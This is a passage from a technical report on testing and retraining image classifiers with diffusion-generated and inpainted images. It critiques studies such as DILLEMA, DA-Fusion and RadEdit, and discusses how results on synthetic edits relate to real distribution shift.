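The same overlap affects the check for side effects. Average accuracy on the original test set fell by only 0.37 points. Vekariya and colleagues trained on altered copies of this set's photographs, with the correct labels, but treat the set as independent because they did not train on the originals. A slightly brighter copy gives the classifier almost as much information as the original, so accuracy could fall more on entirely new photographs.

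Retraining can also lower accuracy on the original test set, depending on how the seeds are chosen. TensorFuzz, an older method, used only about 10% of the CIFAR-100 photographs as seeds. Retraining on its failures raised accuracy on altered images by about 24 points, compared with 84 for the recommended method. It also lowered accuracy on the original test set by 42.77 points. The researchers attribute the difference to the variety of the seeds. Training on many copies of a few photographs would encourage the network to memorise them. Overlap between searches could also contribute, because searches that use so few seeds may rarely choose the same photographs. The choice of coverage criterion made little difference.

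Testing a network on the kinds of change it was trained on can still be useful. If the test photographs are new, a higher score on foggy images shows that the network has learned to handle that simulated fog, though not necessarily anything else. To test for a broader benefit, a developer can leave one type of change out of the training data and measure accuracy on it.

### Rewriting the caption and redrawing the image

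Baresi, Hu and colleagues, in *DILLEMA*, used a diffusion model both to find failures and to retrain the classifier. Their method has five steps.

1. BLIP-2, a captioning model, describes the photograph.
2. LLaMA-2, a language model, lists details that could change without changing the correct answer.
3. The language model suggests alternatives, such as "snowy" for "foggy".
4. It rewrites the caption with some of those alternatives.
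5. ControlNet, a diffusion model that can follow the edges in an existing picture, draws a new image from the new caption.

There is no mask, so every pixel can change, but the edges preserve the layout. In one example, a yellow bird on a twig becomes blue or red. The paper gives the class as "bird", but ImageNet has separate classes for many species, including the yellow goldfinch and the blue indigo bunting. Changing the colour can therefore change the correct label.

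The researchers made five versions each of 25 photographs from all 1,000 ImageNet classes, or 125,000 images.

| Network | Errors on original images | Errors on generated images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 5.26% | 53.29% |
| ResNet-50 | 2.55% | 45.47% |
| ResNet-152 | 1.47% | 42.33% |

The networks made surprisingly few errors on the original images. For comparison, Yun and colleagues, who developed CutMix, measured an error rate of 23.68% for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The photographs here must have been unusually easy for these networks, perhaps because they came from the training set. If so, errors increased partly because the networks had not seen the generated images before. A control that redrew each photograph from its unchanged caption would have helped separate this effect from that of the new details.

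The human checks also conflict. In a random sample of 300 generated images, people found only one that no longer matched its label. Among 100 images that ResNet-18 misclassified, they judged 17.3% invalid. ResNet-18 misclassified 53.29% of the generated images, so if 17.3% of those were invalid, at least 9% of all generated images were invalid. A random sample of 300 should then have contained about 28 invalid images. People answered different types of question about the two samples, which may explain some of the gap.

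Baresi and colleagues then trained ResNet-18 for 90 epochs (passes through the data) on the original and generated images together. They report "a 52.27% increase in accuracy" on the generated images and a 20.19% improvement on the originals. The second figure could mean that the error rate fell by a fifth, from 5.26% to 4.20%. It cannot be a rise in accuracy, either relative or in percentage points, because both would take the network above 100%.

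If the first figure is also a relative fall in errors, the error rate on generated images dropped from 53.29% to about 25%. If it is in percentage points, the rate dropped to about 1%. The paper describes no separate test set of generated images, so the researchers may have tested the network on images it had just trained on, which would make a 1% error rate unsurprising.

They also retrained a network that labels every pixel of simulated street scenes. Its overlap score, which measures how well the labelled regions match the correct ones, rose from 72.45% to 80.32% on generated scenes and from 85.32% to 88.76% on the originals. The share of pedestrian pixels it labelled correctly rose from 38% to 62% on generated scenes. The paper again describes no separate test split. Some pedestrians may also have been missing from the generated scenes. Of the 13 scenes that should have contained pedestrians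 and on which people agreed, they judged that two no longer did.

### Adding generated images to standard alterations

Developers already train most classifiers on simple alterations, such as flips, crops and colour changes. Generated images are worth producing only if they improve robustness beyond what these alterations achieve. Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, tested whether they do, using complete generated images instead of inpainted ones. They replaced some of the real images in each epoch with generated ones and kept the total the same, so the generated images added no training steps.

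They combined the generated images with two other alterations. TrivialAugment applies a randomly chosen simple change, such as a rotation or a colour shift. Style transfer gives a picture the colours and textures of a painting. A network converts the picture and the painting into features, and the program adjusts each of the picture's features c to have the same mean μ and standard deviation σ as the painting's feature s:

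c′ = σ(s) · (c − μ(c))/σ(c) + μ(s)

A second network turns the adjusted features back into an image. The large shapes mostly survive, while the original texture disappears.

The researchers trained a WideResNet, a convolutional network for small images, and tested it on images corrupted with noise, blur, weather effects and similar changes. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. The table gives accuracy on the corrupted images.

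| Other alterations | CIFAR-100, real images only | CIFAR-100, generated images added | TinyImageNet, real images only | TinyImageNet, generated images added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond flips and crops | 48.84% | 51.96% | 24.61% | 33.74% |
| Style transfer | 62.27% | 63.69% | 34.82% | 39.23% |
| TrivialAugment | 65.87% | 67.10% | 39.40% | 45.57% |
| Both | 70.10% | 71.56% | 44.41% | 48.00% |

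Generated images helped in every comparison, but less when the network also trained on images altered in other ways. On CIFAR-100, they added 3.1 points on their own and 1.5 points on top of the other two methods. TrivialAugment, which doesn't need a generator, added 17 points on its own.

A stronger set of simple alterations removed the remaining advantage on CIFAR-100. With TrivialAugment, Random Erasing and noise, the network scored 71.16% on the 15 standard corruptions, compared with 71.14% for the combination of generated images, style transfer and TrivialAugment. On TinyImageNet, however, the combination with generated images scored 49.26%, compared with 40.33% for the simple alterations. It also led on a second benchmark, with corruptions chosen to differ from the standard ones, by 0.4 points on CIFAR-100 and 5.8 on TinyImageNet. Each figure is the best of three runs, so small differences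 are unreliable.

Realism was a poor predictor of which generated images were useful for training. Without style transfer, the generated CIFAR-100 images had an FID of 3.32, where lower means more realistic. Applying style transfer to half of them raised the FID to 13.06, but accuracy on corrupted images was highest at that setting. Siedel and colleagues suggest that generated images have good shapes but slightly wrong textures, so replacing the textures removes a misleading clue. A similar treatment might help with inpainted images, whose filled regions carry traces of the decoder, but the researchers did not test this.

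### What the generator already knows

Generated images may have helped more on TinyImageNet than on CIFAR-100 because the TinyImageNet generator had learned from many real photographs outside the classifier's training set. It was a diffusion model trained on the full ImageNet collection, which has about 1,300 training photographs per class, compared with 500 in TinyImageNet. The CIFAR-100 images came from a model that imitates CIFAR-100's own training set. Siedel and colleagues instead suggest that more complex datasets benefit more. Training the classifier on ImageNet's remaining photographs of the same 200 classes would help separate the two explanations.

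The problem is greater with Stable Diffusion, which was trained on a vast collection of web images. *Effective Data Augmentation With Diffusion Models* (Trabucco, Doherty and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem in few-shot classification, where a classifier has only a few labelled photographs of each class. If a generator was trained on thousands of images of boats, its pictures can give the classifier indirect access to them. The classifier then improves for much the same reason it would if a developer had added more photographs of boats.

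The DA-Fusion method first learns a new "word" for each class. It keeps the generator's weights fixed and adjusts one text vector until that vector helps the generator remove noise from the few labelled photographs. It then adds noise to a real photograph and has the generator remove the noise, guided by the new word. It chooses the amount of noise at random from four levels, so some copies stay close to the original and others change a lot. In the main experiments, each photograph yields ten copies.

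To limit the influence of the generator's earlier knowledge, the researchers tried two defences. The weaker one leaves the class name out of the prompt. The stronger one also changes the generator's weights to erase the class. Given the class name c, the new network learns to return this estimate of the noise, where ε is the original network:

ε(x_t) − η · (ε(x_t, c) − ε(x_t))

This is the guidance formula with the sign reversed. If the original estimate at one position is 0.20 without the class name and 0.30 with it, then at η = 1 the new network is trained to output 0.10. Including the class name in the prompt therefore moves the picture away from that class. Erasing one class took two hours on one graphics processor.

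The researchers trained the last layer of a ResNet-50 for 10,000 steps with each method and tested it on real photographs. The baseline used only flips and rotations. On Pascal VOC and COCO, two collections of everyday scenes, DA-Fusion raised accuracy by up to 10 points with the weaker defence and up to 5 with the stronger one. Real Guidance, an earlier method that includes the class name in its prompts, did no better than the baseline once the classes had been erased.

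This suggests that much of the benefit comes from what the generator had already learned. The comparison is not exact, because erasing a class may also make the images worse in other ways, which would lower the gain too. The erasure may also leave some information about the class in the generator, which would keep the gain higher than it would be after complete erasure.

A third dataset consists of drone photographs of leafy spurge, an invasive weed in North America. When the researchers searched Stable Diffusion's training data for it, the first image of the species was the 35th result, a close-up, and they found no views from above. DA-Fusion still improved accuracy, so generated images can help even when the generator was probably trained on few or no images like the test photographs.

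### Searching for real images instead

A more direct control is to retrain on real images from the generator's training data. For example, a developer who wants more photographs of dogs on beaches can search a web collection for them. If these real images raise accuracy as much as generated images do, the generator adds little beyond what a search could provide. None of the four studies with generated images includes this comparison in its main experiments, so their gains over flips, CutMix or no alteration do not show that generation is better than retrieval.

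For a fair comparison, both sets should have the same number of images and go through the same filter. The developer should remove any retrieved photograph that also appears in the test set. Retrieved images can also have wrong labels, because a caption may mention a dog that is barely visible. People could check a sample from each set to see which has more errors.

Retraining on inpainted images may help more when a scene is rare, as long as the generator can paint it correctly and the classifier will encounter it in use. A search should find plenty of real photos of dogs on beaches but perhaps none of pandas in the back seats of cars. Reporting results for common and rare scenes separately would show whether inpainting helps more with the rare ones.

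### Wrong labels and the share of generated images

Wrong labels do less damage when they are random. Suppose half of the training images are generated and 10% of those have a random wrong label, so 5% of all labels are wrong. The correct label is still by far the most common for any kind of picture, so a classifier that learns these proportions gives the right answer.

Errors that follow a pattern are more harmful. Recolouring birds, for example, could produce blue goldfinches that look like indigo buntings. Suppose 1% of the real training images are correctly labelled buntings, 1.5% of the generated images are blue birds labelled "goldfinch", and recolouring has left no generated blue birds labelled "bunting".

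| Share of generated images | Blue birds labelled "bunting" | Blue birds labelled "goldfinch" | Likely prediction for a blue bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.70% of all images | 0.45% of all images | bunting |
| 50% | 0.50% of all images | 0.75% of all images | goldfinch |

The generated images are equally bad in both rows, but raising their share turns a tolerable number of errors into a fault in the classifier. Overall accuracy would barely fall, because buntings are only a small part of the data. A developer needs to check each class separately, especially those the generator could confuse.

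Even with correct labels, too many generated images can teach a classifier patterns specific to the generator. Trabucco and colleagues control the mix by choosing a real photograph at random for each place in a training batch, then replacing it with one of its generated copies with probability α. They set α to 0.5 throughout, though 0.7 worked marginally better in a separate test. Making 20 copies of each photograph instead of 10 also helped only marginally, and it doubled the number of images to generate.

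Siedel and colleagues found that the best share of generated images was about 50% on the CIFAR datasets and 60% on TinyImageNet when they also used style transfer and TrivialAugment. Strong simple alterations reduced both the best share and the benefit of adding generated images.

Their estimate of the best share of generated images is probably too high. They chose it using a fifth of the training photographs, set aside for validation, but the generator had learned from the whole training set. Its pictures therefore carried information about the validation photographs, which made a high share look better than it was. The researchers acknowledge this bias. To avoid it, a developer must set the validation photographs aside before training the generator, or collect new ones.

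### A fair retraining experiment

A developer could find out whether inpainted backgrounds improve a dog classifier by retraining it in several ways from the same starting weights, then testing each version on new photographs of dogs in unusual places. These results are invented.

| Training images | Accuracy on new photographs |
|---|---|
| Original photographs only | 70% |
| Originals with simple alterations | 75% |
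| The same, plus control edits | 76% |
| The same simple alterations, plus inpainted backgrounds | 78% |
| The same simple alterations, plus retrieved real photographs | 80% |

The developer could truthfully report a gain of 8 points from the first row to the fourth, but only 2 of those points come from the new backgrounds. Simple alterations account for 5 and the control edits for 1. Real photographs help more than the new backgrounds do.

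Every version of the classifier should have the same number of training steps. If a developer adds ten copies of each of 1,000 photographs to the training set and trains for 90 epochs, the network processes 990,000 images instead of 90,000. The extra training alone could change its accuracy. Neither Vekariya and colleagues nor Baresi and colleagues report results for a network that had the same amount of retraining on unaltered images.

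The gain from generated images can also be compared with the gain from more real photographs. Suppose a classifier with four real photographs per class is 60% accurate, and adding generated images raises this to 65%. If eight real photographs per class give 68%, the generated images help about as much as two or three more real ones per class. Labelling those might be cheaper than running a generator and checking its images. Trabucco and colleagues tested each method with different numbers of real photographs, so their results allow this kind of comparison.

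The developer should split the photographs into training and test sets before altering any of them, so that versions of the same photograph never appear in both. The main test set should consist of real photographs, chosen without regard to which ones the original classifier got wrong. A second test set of generated images can show whether retraining fixed the faults the developer had found, but improvement on that set alone might mean only that the classifier has adapted to the generator.

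The test also needs enough photographs to measure the difference in accuracy between two versions of a classifier. If exactly one of the two versions is right on 6% of the photographs, a test with 300 photographs gives a 95% interval of about 2.8 points either way for that difference. Narrowing the interval to 1 point either way takes about 2,300 photographs. Training is partly random, so the developer should also train each version several times and report all the runs instead of the best one.

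## What do results on generated images say about real distribution shift?

If a classifier gets 13% of a set of inpainted images wrong, its error rate on photographs from new conditions could be higher or lower. The two rates are averages over different images. One covers the edits that a generator makes from the seed images, and the other covers the images that the classifier receives in use:

R_edit = E over x ∼ S and x′ ∼ G(x) of [f(x′) ≠ y′]

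R_use = E over (x, y) ∼ U of [f(x) ≠ y]

E is the average, and each bracket equals 1 when the classifier is wrong and 0 when it is right. S is the set of seed images. G(x) is the distribution of edited images that the tester's masks, prompts and generator produce from the seed image x, and y′ is the correct label of the edited image. U is the distribution of images the classifier receives in use.

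Dividing the images by setting shows when the first average is a good estimate of the second. Suppose setting k makes up a share q_k of the edits and a share p_k of the images in use, with error rates of e_k and u_k. Then:

R_edit − R_use = Σ (q_k − p_k)·e_k + Σ p_k·(e_k − u_k)

The first sum is the effect of wrong frequencies, such as too many beaches. The second is the effect of wrong content, such as generated beaches that are harder to classify than real ones. The estimate is accurate only if both sums are close to zero or happen to cancel.

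In an invented example, a tester makes equal numbers of edits in four settings for a dog classifier.

| Setting | Share of edits | Share in use | Error on edits | Error on real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 25% | 60% | 4% | 5% |
| Street | 25% | 30% | 8% | 12% |
| Beach | 25% | 8% | 16% | 14% |
| Snow | 25% | 2% | 24% | 20% |
| Average | | | 13.0% | 8.1% |

Weighting the edited images by how often each setting occurs in use lowers their average error from 13.0% to 6.6%. This corrects the frequencies, but the estimate is now too low because the generated homes and streets were easier to classify than the real ones. The tester could not discover this from the edited images alone.

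Accuracy can change when only the frequencies of different kinds of images change. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) illustrates this with a test set made of easy and hard images.

Generated content may also differ from real content. In *Are Images Indistinguishable to Humans Also Indistinguishable to Classifiers?* (2024), most networks trained to distinguish real images from the output of diffusion models were over 98% accurate. Those images were generated in full, so inpainted ones may be harder to detect. Even a detectable difference may not affect whether a network recognises a dog.

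### Three claims of increasing strength

A tester can draw three kinds of conclusion from edited images, and each needs more evidence than the one before.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What edited images can provide |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier has a failure | One valid image that it gets wrong | All of it |
| Changing this factor causes more errors | Pairs of images that differ only in this factor | Most of it, if the generator changes nothing else |
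| Accuracy in use will be a certain value | Labelled images from use, or a proven way to predict the result on them | Only part of it |

If a classifier mislabels a single generated image of a dog on a beach, that shows a failure exists, provided that people recognise the dog and such a scene could occur. Finding no failures is much weaker evidence that the classifier is reliable. If a classifier gets 300 random edits right, its error rate on edits of that kind could still be as high as 1%, and its error rate on other kinds is unknown.

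Showing that a change of background causes errors requires many image pairs and a control edit. Even then, the experiment shows only that the generator's beaches cause more errors than its car interiors. The result extends to real beaches only if the generated ones have similar light, clutter and colours. A few dozen real photographs could be enough to reveal a large mismatch between the two.

The claim about accuracy in use is different because adding more edited images doesn't correct a biased mixture. A modest number of real photographs is often more useful. If a classifier misclassifies 8% of 300 photographs randomly chosen from use, the 95% confidence interval for its error rate extends about 3 percentage points either way. Edited images are most useful for this claim when such photographs don't yet exist, for example before a hospital installs a new scanner. The tester then has to rely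 on evidence that results on altered images have predicted results on real ones before.

### Does robustness to synthetic changes carry over?

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) is the largest comparison of this kind in this report. It tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. The synthetic conditions included the corruptions of ImageNet-C, style transfer and adversarial attacks. The natural ones used unmodified images from other sources, with labels that people had checked.

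A classifier that does well on one test set usually does well on others, so the researchers needed to separate robustness from general accuracy. They fitted a curve, β, that predicts accuracy under a shift from ordinary accuracy, using only the 78 models trained on ImageNet without any special method for robustness. Effective robustness is the difference between a classifier's actual accuracy under the shift and this prediction:

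ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the ordinary test set and acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted one. The curve is a straight line after both accuracies have been converted to log-odds:

log[β/(1 − β)] = a · log[acc₁/(1 − acc₁)] + b

The strongest example on ImageNetV2, a repeat of ImageNet's original collection process, was EfficientNet-L2 trained with a method called NoisyStudent and 300 million extra images. The curve predicted that its accuracy would fall by 8.6 points, but it fell by 7.5. If its ordinary accuracy is A, then:

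ρ = (A − 7.5) − (A − 8.6) = 1.1 points

A training method can give a classifier positive effective robustness and still make it less accurate under a shift. Taori and colleagues also define relative robustness, τ, as the change in accuracy under the shift when a developer applies a method to an existing model. On one test with video frames, versions of ResNet-50 trained against adversarial attacks had an average effective robustness of 4.3 points but an average relative robustness of −8.5. On average, they were more accurate under the shift than expected from their ordinary accuracy, but less accurate under it than a ResNet-50 without this training.

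Researchers don't fully understand why accuracy on one test set predicts accuracy on another so well. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) offers a simple model in which each classifier has a level of skill and each image has a level of difficulty. If difficulty follows a bell curve and the new images are harder on average, the classifiers' accuracies on the two test sets fall on a straight line after a rescaling similar to log-odds. The model assumes that the same images are hard for every classifier. A classifier would then have effective robustness if it did better on some difficult images than its overall skill suggests.

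The next table shows how well ordinary accuracy predicted accuracy on four real test sets. The last two columns give the correlation, across models, between robustness to synthetic changes and effective robustness on each set.

| Real test set | Images | Fit with ordinary accuracy (r²) | Correlation with corruptions (r) | Correlation with attacks (r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | New images collected like ImageNet | 1.00 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
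| ObjectNet | Objects in varied scenes | 0.95 | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | Video frames | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| YTBB-Robust | Video frames | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.36 |

Taori and colleagues conclude that synthetic tests are at most weak predictors of robustness to natural shifts. That fits ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet but is a little too strong for the video frames, where a correlation of 0.61 accounts for about 37% of the variation between models. Video often contains blur and compression, so the synthetic corruptions may have resembled the two video test sets more closely than the others. This explanation has some support, because training a ResNet-50 on JPEG-compressed images raised its accuracy on YTBB-Robust by 6.3 points, while such gains did not appear consistently on the other sets.

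ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet's classes, is a similar exception. A model trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, two methods that alter images, had an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R. Training on synthetic changes can therefore help with a real shift, but a method that helps with renditions may do little for new photographs.

Correlation also does not guarantee that training on a change will help. Robustness to altered brightness or Gaussian blur was among the better predictors of results on new image collections, but models trained on these changes had no substantial effective robustness on those collections. A tester might still use blur to compare classifiers.

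All of these models date from 2020 or earlier, before CLIP, so the conclusions may not hold for classifiers trained on captions. The study suggests that a large and varied training set can help, but not consistently. Models trained on a billion Instagram images had an effective robustness of up to 1.5 points on the new collections, while one trained on 300 million images from Google scored −0.23.

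### Training on one kind of noise

Robustness to one synthetic change may not carry over even to another that looks similar. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained networks like ResNet-50 from scratch on ImageNet photographs grouped into 16 everyday classes. Some networks were trained on images with salt-and-pepper noise and others on images with uniform noise, which adds a random value from a fixed range to each pixel.

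Each network was trained on either uniform or salt-and-pepper noise. It did better than people on that kind of noise but was close to guessing on the other, although the two look much alike to a person. Training one network on every alteration in the experiment except uniform noise, and another on every alteration except salt-and-pepper noise, did not solve the problem.

| Training | Accuracy on the noise in question |
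|---|---|
| Guessing among 16 classes | 6% |
| All other alterations | 11–14% |
| That kind of noise only | Over 70% |

The noise levels were fairly strong, and the networks trained on about a fifth of the usual ImageNet photographs, so a modern classifier with more varied training might do better. For inpainting, the experiment is mainly a reason not to judge similarity by eye. Two kinds of noise that look alike to people can affect a network very differently, and so might a generated beach and a real one.

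### Do generative edits predict better than noise?

Generated edits could predict robustness to real shifts better than noise does, because they change the same things as many of those shifts, such as scenery, weather and the shape of objects. The ObjectNet result makes this plausible. ObjectNet's photographs show objects in varied scenes, and robustness to corruptions did not predict effective robustness on them. Replacing backgrounds imitates that shift more closely than adding noise does.

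Some evidence suggests that generated edits and pixel changes test different abilities. In *Investigating Distributional Robustness*, Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020) altered the internal activity of BigGAN, a GAN that generates images of ImageNet classes. Changes in its early layers affect properties such as an object's shape, and changes in its late layers affect fine texture. For each picture, a program gradually allowed larger changes until the classifier gave a randomly chosen wrong answer. People then removed pictures that no longer showed their original class.

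The table gives the average size of the change required. Larger values mean a more robust classifier, and only values in the same column are comparable.

| Classifier | All layers | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 4.2 | 89 | 4.2 | 7.4 |
| ResNet-50, trained against pixel attacks (version 1) | 36 | 33 | 21 | 141 |
| ResNet-50, trained against pixel attacks (version 2) | 35 | 29 | 22 | 102 |
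| EfficientNet-B4 with NoisyStudent | 36 | 97 | 22 | 24 |

Training against pixel attacks made ResNet-50 much more robust to changes in texture but less robust to changes in shape. Dunn and colleagues call such training counterproductive, which is true for changes to the early layers. But when the program could change every layer, the networks trained this way withstood changes more than eight times as large as the ordinary network did. The program searched for failures, and nobody compared its results with real photographs of the same changes. The experiment therefore shows that a pixel test can miss a weakness to changes in shape, but it doesn't show that the generated test predicts errors in use.

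ImageNet-E, ObjectCompose and LANCE also leave this question open, because their main comparisons are between edited images and their originals, without real photographs of the same changes. IRUO includes real and artificial obstructions, but the artificial ones are boxes and cut-outs. In the results described here, none of these works reports a correlation across many classifiers between accuracy on generated edits and accuracy on matching real shifts.

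Such a correlation would be easy to misread. *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization* (2022) reports that the stability of 150 models under rotation correlated with their accuracy on various ImageNet test sets (r above 0.915), but this may be because models that are better in general do well on both measures. An invented example with four classifiers shows how the same could happen with inpainting. Suppose the baseline predicts accuracy 10 points below normal on edits and 15 points below normal on real shifted photographs.

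| Classifier | Ordinary images | Edits | Real shift | Effective robustness on edits | Effective robustness on real shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 61% | 56% | +1 | +1 |
| B | 75% | 64% | 59% | −1 | −1 |
| C | 80% | 69% | 66% | −1 | +1 |
| D | 85% | 76% | 69% | +1 | −1 |

Accuracy on the edits has a correlation of 0.97 with accuracy on the real shift. But effective robustness on the edits has zero correlation with effective robustness on the real shift, so the edits don't help predict accuracy on the real shift once accuracy on the ordinary test set is known.

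A study to settle the question could work as follows.

1. Choose a real change that a generator can imitate, such as dogs in unusual places, and collect labelled photographs of it.
2. Inpaint the same places behind dogs from ordinary photographs, and make noisy copies of the same seed images at several strengths.
3. Have people remove invalid images from every set without knowing the classifiers' answers.
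4. Test many classifiers of different kinds on all the sets and calculate each one's effective robustness on the edits, the noisy copies and the real photographs.
5. Check whether the edits or the noisy copies better predict results on the real photographs for classifiers left out of the calculation.

The number of classifiers matters as much as the number of images. With 30 independent classifiers, a measured correlation of 0.5 has a 95% interval of about 0.17 to 0.73. With 100, the interval is about 0.34 to 0.63. Ten sizes of the same network are not ten independent classifiers, because they probably share many weaknesses. The researchers should also repeat the study with other kinds of image changes, since a generator may produce realistic beaches but unrealistic fog.

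They would also need to train each classifier more than once. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) found that repeated training runs with nearly equal accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images sometimes differed significantly on shifted ones. A run that did well on one shift was not much more likely to do well on another. The strongest correlation was between a set of sketches and ImageNet-R, which also contains many sketch-like images, and even there results on one set accounted for only 14% of the variation in the other.

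### Correlations that the generator has learned

A generator learns which things appear together in its training images, so it may change several of them when the tester wants to change only one. A prompt for snow might also add dim light and pine trees. If the classifier then fails, the tester may wrongly blame the snow.

A pneumothorax is a leak of air between the lung and the chest wall that makes the lung collapse. Doctors often treat it with a tube called a chest drain, so drains and pneumothoraces usually appear together in chest X-rays. In *RadEdit*, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) trained a diffusion model on 487,680 chest X-rays. When they used it to remove a pneumothorax with LANCE's editing method, which uses no mask, the drain could disappear as well. An image without the drain can't test whether a classifier mistakes the drain for the disease.

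Their own method uses two masks. The edit mask, m, marks what should change, such as the pneumothorax. The keep mask, k, marks what must stay the same, such as the drain. At each step, the program applies the prompt only inside the edit mask:

ε = m · ε̃ + (1 − m) · ε_θ(x_t)

Here ε̃ is the noise estimate with guidance from the prompt and ε_θ(x_t) is the estimate without it. After the program has used ε to calculate a slightly cleaner image, it restores the region in the keep mask from a noisy version of the original, x̂:

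x_{t−1} ← k · x̂_{t−1} + (1 − k) · x_{t−1}

Ordinary inpainting keeps everything outside a single mask unchanged, which can leave a visible edge. This method lets the area outside both masks change slightly so that the edited region fits. The method works only if the two features occupy different places. If a drain crosses the pneumothorax, no mask can completely separate them.

To measure how well the method preserves other structures, the researchers added fluid to images of healthy lungs and had a segmentation model outline the lungs. The overlap with the correct outline, where 100 is perfect, was 95.5 on the original images, 93.9 after their edits and about 80 after edits with LANCE's method. The fluid itself may make the lungs harder to outline, so the small drop after their edits does not necessarily mean that the lungs moved.

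### Simulated shifts in chest X-rays

Pérez-García and colleagues simulated three shifts. To simulate a change of hospital, they trained a COVID-19 classifier on positive images from one collection and negative images from another. The classifier could succeed by recognising the source, for instance from the letters marking the left or right side of the body. They removed the signs of disease from 2,774 positive images but kept the marks that identified their source. To simulate a change in how disease appears, they removed the pneumothorax from images with a chest drain.

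In each case, this classifier was compared with one whose training made the shortcut less useful. For COVID-19, the second classifier was trained on positive and negative images from the same source. For pneumothorax, it was trained on a different dataset and also learned to outline drains.

| Classifier | Accuracy on real test images | Accuracy on edited images |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, two sources | 99.1% | 5.5% |
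| COVID-19, one source | 74.4% | 76.0% |
| Pneumothorax, ordinary training | 93.3% | 17.9% |
| Pneumothorax, with drains outlined | 93.7% | 81.7% |

The first and third classifiers nearly always predicted a disease that was no longer in the image. The other two did much better on the same edits, which is good evidence that the shortcuts caused most of the failures. Earlier research on real X-rays found the same two weaknesses, which makes the conclusion more convincing.

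The table's comparison is less precise than it looks because every edited image is negative, while the real test sets contain both positive and negative images. A classifier that always answered "no disease" would score 100% on the edits. Accuracy on real negative images would be a better reference. A control edit that repainted the diseased region with the disease still present would also help measure the effect of the traces the generator leaves.

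Results on edited images also varied more between training runs. Over five runs, the standard deviation for the pneumothorax classifier with outlined drains was 1.3 points on real images and 7.1 on edited ones. Part of this variation may come from using only negative images, because a small change in how readily a network predicts disease moves all the errors in the same direction.

After filtering, the researchers had 628 edited images showing a drain but no pneumothorax, a rare case with only 16 examples in the real test set. The 16 real images are still a useful check. If a classifier got three of them right, the 95% interval for its accuracy would run from about 4% to 46%, which is too wide to confirm a figure of 17.9% but would rule out anything close to 93.3%.

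How much this weakness matters depends on how common the case is. Only 1% of the images in the pneumothorax dataset show a drain without the disease. If the test set has the same share and accuracy on real cases is also 17.9%, the classifier must be about 94.1% accurate on everything else to reach 93.3% overall. Suppose a hospital uses it to check whether treatment has worked, so that 20% of the images show a drain and no pneumothorax. Its overall accuracy would then be:

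0.80 × 94.1% + 0.20 × 17.9% ≈ 79%

For the third shift, a change in the patients, the researchers added fluid, pacemakers or consolidation (areas of lung filled with material such as fluid) to X-rays of mostly healthy people. They tested two models that outline the lungs, one trained on mostly healthy patients and the other on a larger, more varied group. The table shows how much each model's outline overlaps with the correct one.

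| Images | Trained on mostly healthy patients | Trained on varied patients |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.4 | 95.5 |
| Fluid added | 93.8 | 93.9 |
| Pacemaker added | 85.0 | 87.3 |
| Consolidation added | 85.9 | 88.1 |

The model trained on healthy patients was better than the other model on the original images but 0.1 to 2.3 points worse after each edit. A hospital that chose between them by testing only on healthy patients might therefore choose the wrong one, though the gaps after editing are small. Both models lost a lot of accuracy on pacemakers and consolidation, and it is unclear how much of that loss came from unrealistic edits.

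Medical inpainting has grown quickly since then, but its validation has lagged. In their July 2026 review, Mangussi and colleagues found 60 studies that used diffusion models for medical inpainting, mainly to remove image faults, create training data, replace diseased tissue with healthy-looking tissue or detect abnormalities. Replacing diseased tissue is the same kind of edit that exposed the chest-drain shortcut, so some of these tools could also make test images. However, the review reports a lack of standard benchmarks, limited variety in the datasets and restricted validation across clinical settings. A classifier's results on anatomically plausible generated images are therefore not yet good evidence that it will perform equally well on real patients.

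### Shifts that edited images miss

Generated images can only test a model on changes that the generator can paint. The generator may never have learned what a rare disease looks like, or it may lose details that a doctor would need. Pérez-García and colleagues also could not test how their segmentation models handle an enlarged heart, because enlarging the heart would change the correct outline of the lungs, and the existing labels would no longer match the edited images.

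Inpainting also misses some kinds of shift because it preserves most of the seed image. Putting a new beach behind a dog does not change the camera, its height or the dog's pose. If a developer plans to move a classifier from phone photographs to security cameras, thousands of new backgrounds will leave the most important changes untested. Simple alterations such as blur and noise may cover some of them better.

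Testers also miss changes they don't think to request. The COVID-19 and pneumothorax tests both targeted weaknesses that other researchers had already found in real images. Pérez-García and colleagues acknowledge that people must first examine the data and models to guess where failures might occur. A language model can generate more prompts, as in LANCE, but these are unlikely to include changes that are hard to describe in words, such as a slight difference in how a scanner processes contrast.

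The tester can bound the effect of these gaps on the error rate. Suppose the edited images represent 90% of the images in use well, the classifier's error rate on that part is 6.6%, and nothing is known about the other 10%. The overall error rate could be anywhere from 5.9%, if the classifier gets all the untested images right, to 15.9%, if it gets them all wrong. Making more edits of the same kinds would not narrow this range.

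Changes in class frequency are easier to handle. Suppose a test set contains equal numbers of dogs and wolves, and the classifier's error rates are 5% on dogs and 30% on wolves. The average error is 17.5%. If 95% of the images classified in use show dogs and the rest show wolves, the expected error is 6.25%. The tester can calculate this by weighting each test image by its class's share in use divided by that class's share of the test set, which gives 1.9 for dogs and 0.1 for wolves. The same method works for settings, or for combinations of class and setting.

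Reweighting makes an estimate less precise when the weights are very unequal. The effective number of images is:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

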